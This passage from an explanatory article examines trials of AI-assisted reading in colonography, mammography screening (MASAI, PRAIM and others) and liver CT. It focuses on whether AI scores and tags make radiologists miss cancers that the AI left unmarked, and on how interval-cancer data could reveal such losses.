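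| Sensitivity for polyps of 6 mm or more | +9.0 | No significant increase |
| Sensitivity for polyps of 5 mm or less | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Specificity | −2.5 (not significant) | −2.2 (not significant) |

Second-reader use raised sensitivity even compared with a separate unaided reading, so if radiologists shortened their first search, they missed fewer additional polyps than the AI's marks helped them find. Second-reader use also did better than concurrent use, which is consistent with the idea that searching unaided first helps radiologists find unmarked polyps. But these totals combine marked and unmarked polyps, and radiologists might also have accepted more correct marks or benefited from looking at the scan twice.

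### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, a mammography screening trial at four sites in Sweden, provides the largest randomised evidence. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

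| Risk score | Number of readers | Marks on suspicious spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | None |
| 8 or 9 | One | Available |
| 10 | Two | Available |

The software hid its marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on at the end of each reading. The marks therefore served as a second reader, but radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and it could influence their first search.

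Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know how common cancer was at each score, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. The researchers call this "a beneficial bias". But a radiologist who knows that cancer is rare at low scores also has reason to search a low-scoring mammogram less and to demand more evidence before recalling the woman.

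Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from their rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
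| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, which met the trial's goal of ruling out a rise of 20 percent or more. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres (38 versus 48).

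Sensitivity in the trial was the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4 percent. About two thirds of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from detecting more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

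Radiologists' trust in the software may have grown during the trial. In interim results for about 80,000 women, reported by Springer Medicine, 244 cancers were detected in the AI group and 203 in the control group. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 among the remaining women, a much larger relative difference. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the software and trusted it more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. The change could also be due to chance.

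Radiologists soon learn whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but they may not learn of a cancer they missed until years later.

### Normal tags and alerts in German screening

The German PRAIM study used alerts after radiologists had finished a reading, but it also showed them some of the AI's conclusions beforehand. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI support. At least one of the two readers used it for 260,739 women, who made up the AI group.

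The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, and radiologists saw this tag in their worklist before reading. For the most suspicious examinations, it displayed an alert only if the radiologist had called them normal. The alert showed the suspicious region and a prompt to reconsider.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Alerts appeared on 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted 1,077. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

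Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is true only if the radiologists read as carefully as they would have without the alerts, and if the other reader would not have caught the cancers. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women. After adjustment for differences between the groups, total detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. The total gain was at least as large as the alerts' contribution, so there is no sign of a large loss elsewhere. But the confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000, so a large loss can't be ruled out.

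The tags are more likely than the alerts to cause such a loss. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The viewer had a tab that showed tagged examinations one after another for faster reading. Tagged examinations are probably easier to read, and the study could not measure reading times in the control group, so it does not show how much time the tags saved.

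The software also analysed the control group's mammograms, which makes it possible to compare tagged examinations between the groups.

| Examinations the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers diagnosed | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers diagnosed per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

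Radiologists in the AI group found cancers in these examinations at 0.55 times the control group's rate (rough 95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 1.00). We would expect this pattern if the tags made radiologists miss cancers. A general reluctance to refer does not explain it, because radiologists in both groups referred a similar share of women to a conference.

But how radiologists chose their viewer might explain it. Some preferred another viewer for suspicious cases, partly because that viewer made conferences with colleagues easier. A radiologist who noticed a cancer on a tagged examination could have switched viewers before submitting the report, which would have moved the cancer into the control group. These raw counts also lack the adjustments that Eisemann and colleagues made to their main results.

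The figures 20 and 25 are counts of cancers that the AI classed as normal but radiologists found. They exclude cancers that the radiologists also missed, which would appear only in later follow-up.

Reading all the tagged examinations in the AI group once, at the average of 39 seconds each, would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of those 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group's advantage in detection would have fallen only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. A Spanish study tested such a strategy among 31,301 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI cleared low-risk examinations and radiologists read only the rest, much as in alarm-only baggage screening.

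### Checks that stay hidden until the reading is finished

AI can also check mammograms without showing radiologists its results while they read. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus conference then reviewed every case that either radiologist found suspicious or that the AI, Transpara, gave a score of 10.

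Together, the radiologists and AI found 115 cancers:

| | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Found by at least one radiologist and the AI | 92 |
| Found only by radiologists | 13 |
| Found only by the AI | 10 |

Finding the ten extra cancers required 861 more conference reviews and 149 more recalls. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type with a relatively good prognosis. The 13 that it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are often aggressive.

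One of those four was in a 65-year-old woman whose mammogram had an AI score of only 2. Only one of the two radiologists found it. Under the Swedish trial's rules, a single radiologist would have read her mammogram, knowing that the AI had scored it as low-risk. Even if the score had no influence on the reading, her mammogram could have gone to the radiologist who missed the lesion.

The radiologists could not see the AI's results, so a low score could not reassure them about a particular woman. They could still have read less carefully in general because they knew the AI would check every case. Lehnen and colleagues could not test for this without a comparison group. Their totals also exclude any cancer that both radiologists and the AI missed.

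Retrospective studies avoid this kind of reliance because the radiologists read the images before the AI was involved. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports on a French study of 55,589 mammograms. According to the trial record on MedPath, the mammograms dated from 2015 to 2019, and the first reader had called them all normal or benign. Of 12 additional cancers, 11 were among the 23 percent of examinations that the AI did not class as low-risk, a group of nearly 13,000 mammograms that radiologists would have had to recheck.

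Such studies measure what AI could add to readings made without it. They cannot show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew AI would check their work. This limits much of the evidence on AI in screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, 11 of them classed as retrospective simulations, and found almost identical detection with AI and with double reading (ratio 1.01). A simulation that combines AI output with old human decisions assumes that those decisions would have been the same with AI in use.

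Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, tested LiON, an AI system for detecting liver lesions, on contrast-enhanced CT scans. As an additional reader for 10,333 patients in routine care, it helped identify 51 lesions that radiologists had overlooked, 15 of them malignant. As a result, doctors amended 37 reports and referred 22 cases to specialist teams.

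These checks found an overlooked lesion in about one of every 200 patients and an overlooked cancer in about one of every 700. But all the patients had the AI check, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists overlooked more lesions than they would have without it. A randomised trial could show this, and Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT* describes a planned one that will compare AI-assisted and standard reading of liver scans, with missed malignant lesions as its main outcome. That trial has not started recruiting.

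### What interval cancers could reveal

When a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI also left unmarked, the cancer does not appear in the counts of detected cancers, recalls or accepted alerts. It may be found as an interval cancer or, if it grows slowly, not until the next screening or later.

Even the total number of interval cancers could hide a loss, because gains on marked lesions can outweigh losses on unmarked ones, as the break-even formula showed. To see how this could happen in the Swedish trial, we can estimate the AI scores of the control group's 93 interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening, found that version 1.7 of the software, the version used in Sweden, gave a score of 10 to 45 percent of interval cancers and 87 percent of cancers detected at screening.

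Applying the 45 percent figure to the Swedish control group gives the first column below. The other two columns are invented, but both match the AI group's actual total.

| Interval cancers | Control group, estimated | AI group if both kinds fell equally | AI group if low-scoring ones rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score of 10 | 42 | 37 | 20 |
| Lower score | 51 | 45 | 62 |
| Total | 93 | 82 | 82 |

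In the last column, the total falls by 12 percent even though interval cancers with lower scores rise by about a fifth. Readers cannot tell this case apart from the one in the previous column using the published totals.

Telling them apart would require published counts of detected and interval cancers at each AI score for both groups. The control group originally had no scores because the researchers did not run the AI on its mammograms. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is now doing so. The team plans to test whether AI led to fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. The same data could show whether radiologists missed more cancers on low-risk examinations.

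The breakdown should also show whether the AI marked the cancer itself, because the score for the whole examination may come from a mark in the wrong place. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, one woman had a score of 10 because of a finding in her right breast, but her cancer was in the left.

If radiologists in the Swedish trial missed more cancers with low AI scores, the scores might have made them less careful, or a second reader might have found the cancers. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the single reader in the AI group with one reader in the control group, if the trial recorded that reader's decisions before the two readers conferred.

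The comparison would also include only about 50 low-scoring interval cancers in each group, so the rate would have to rise by nearly half before the difference was statistically significant. Many interval cancers were not visible at screening, so no reader could have found them. Lång's team is reviewing the trial's interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. Restricting the comparison to those would make it more relevant to how radiologists read, but would leave even fewer cancers.

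PRAIM could provide a larger test, since it covered more than four times as many women and already has AI results for both groups. Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of follow-up. Linking the interval cancers to the normal tags would show whether radiologists in the AI group had a lower detection rate on tagged examinations because they missed more cancers.
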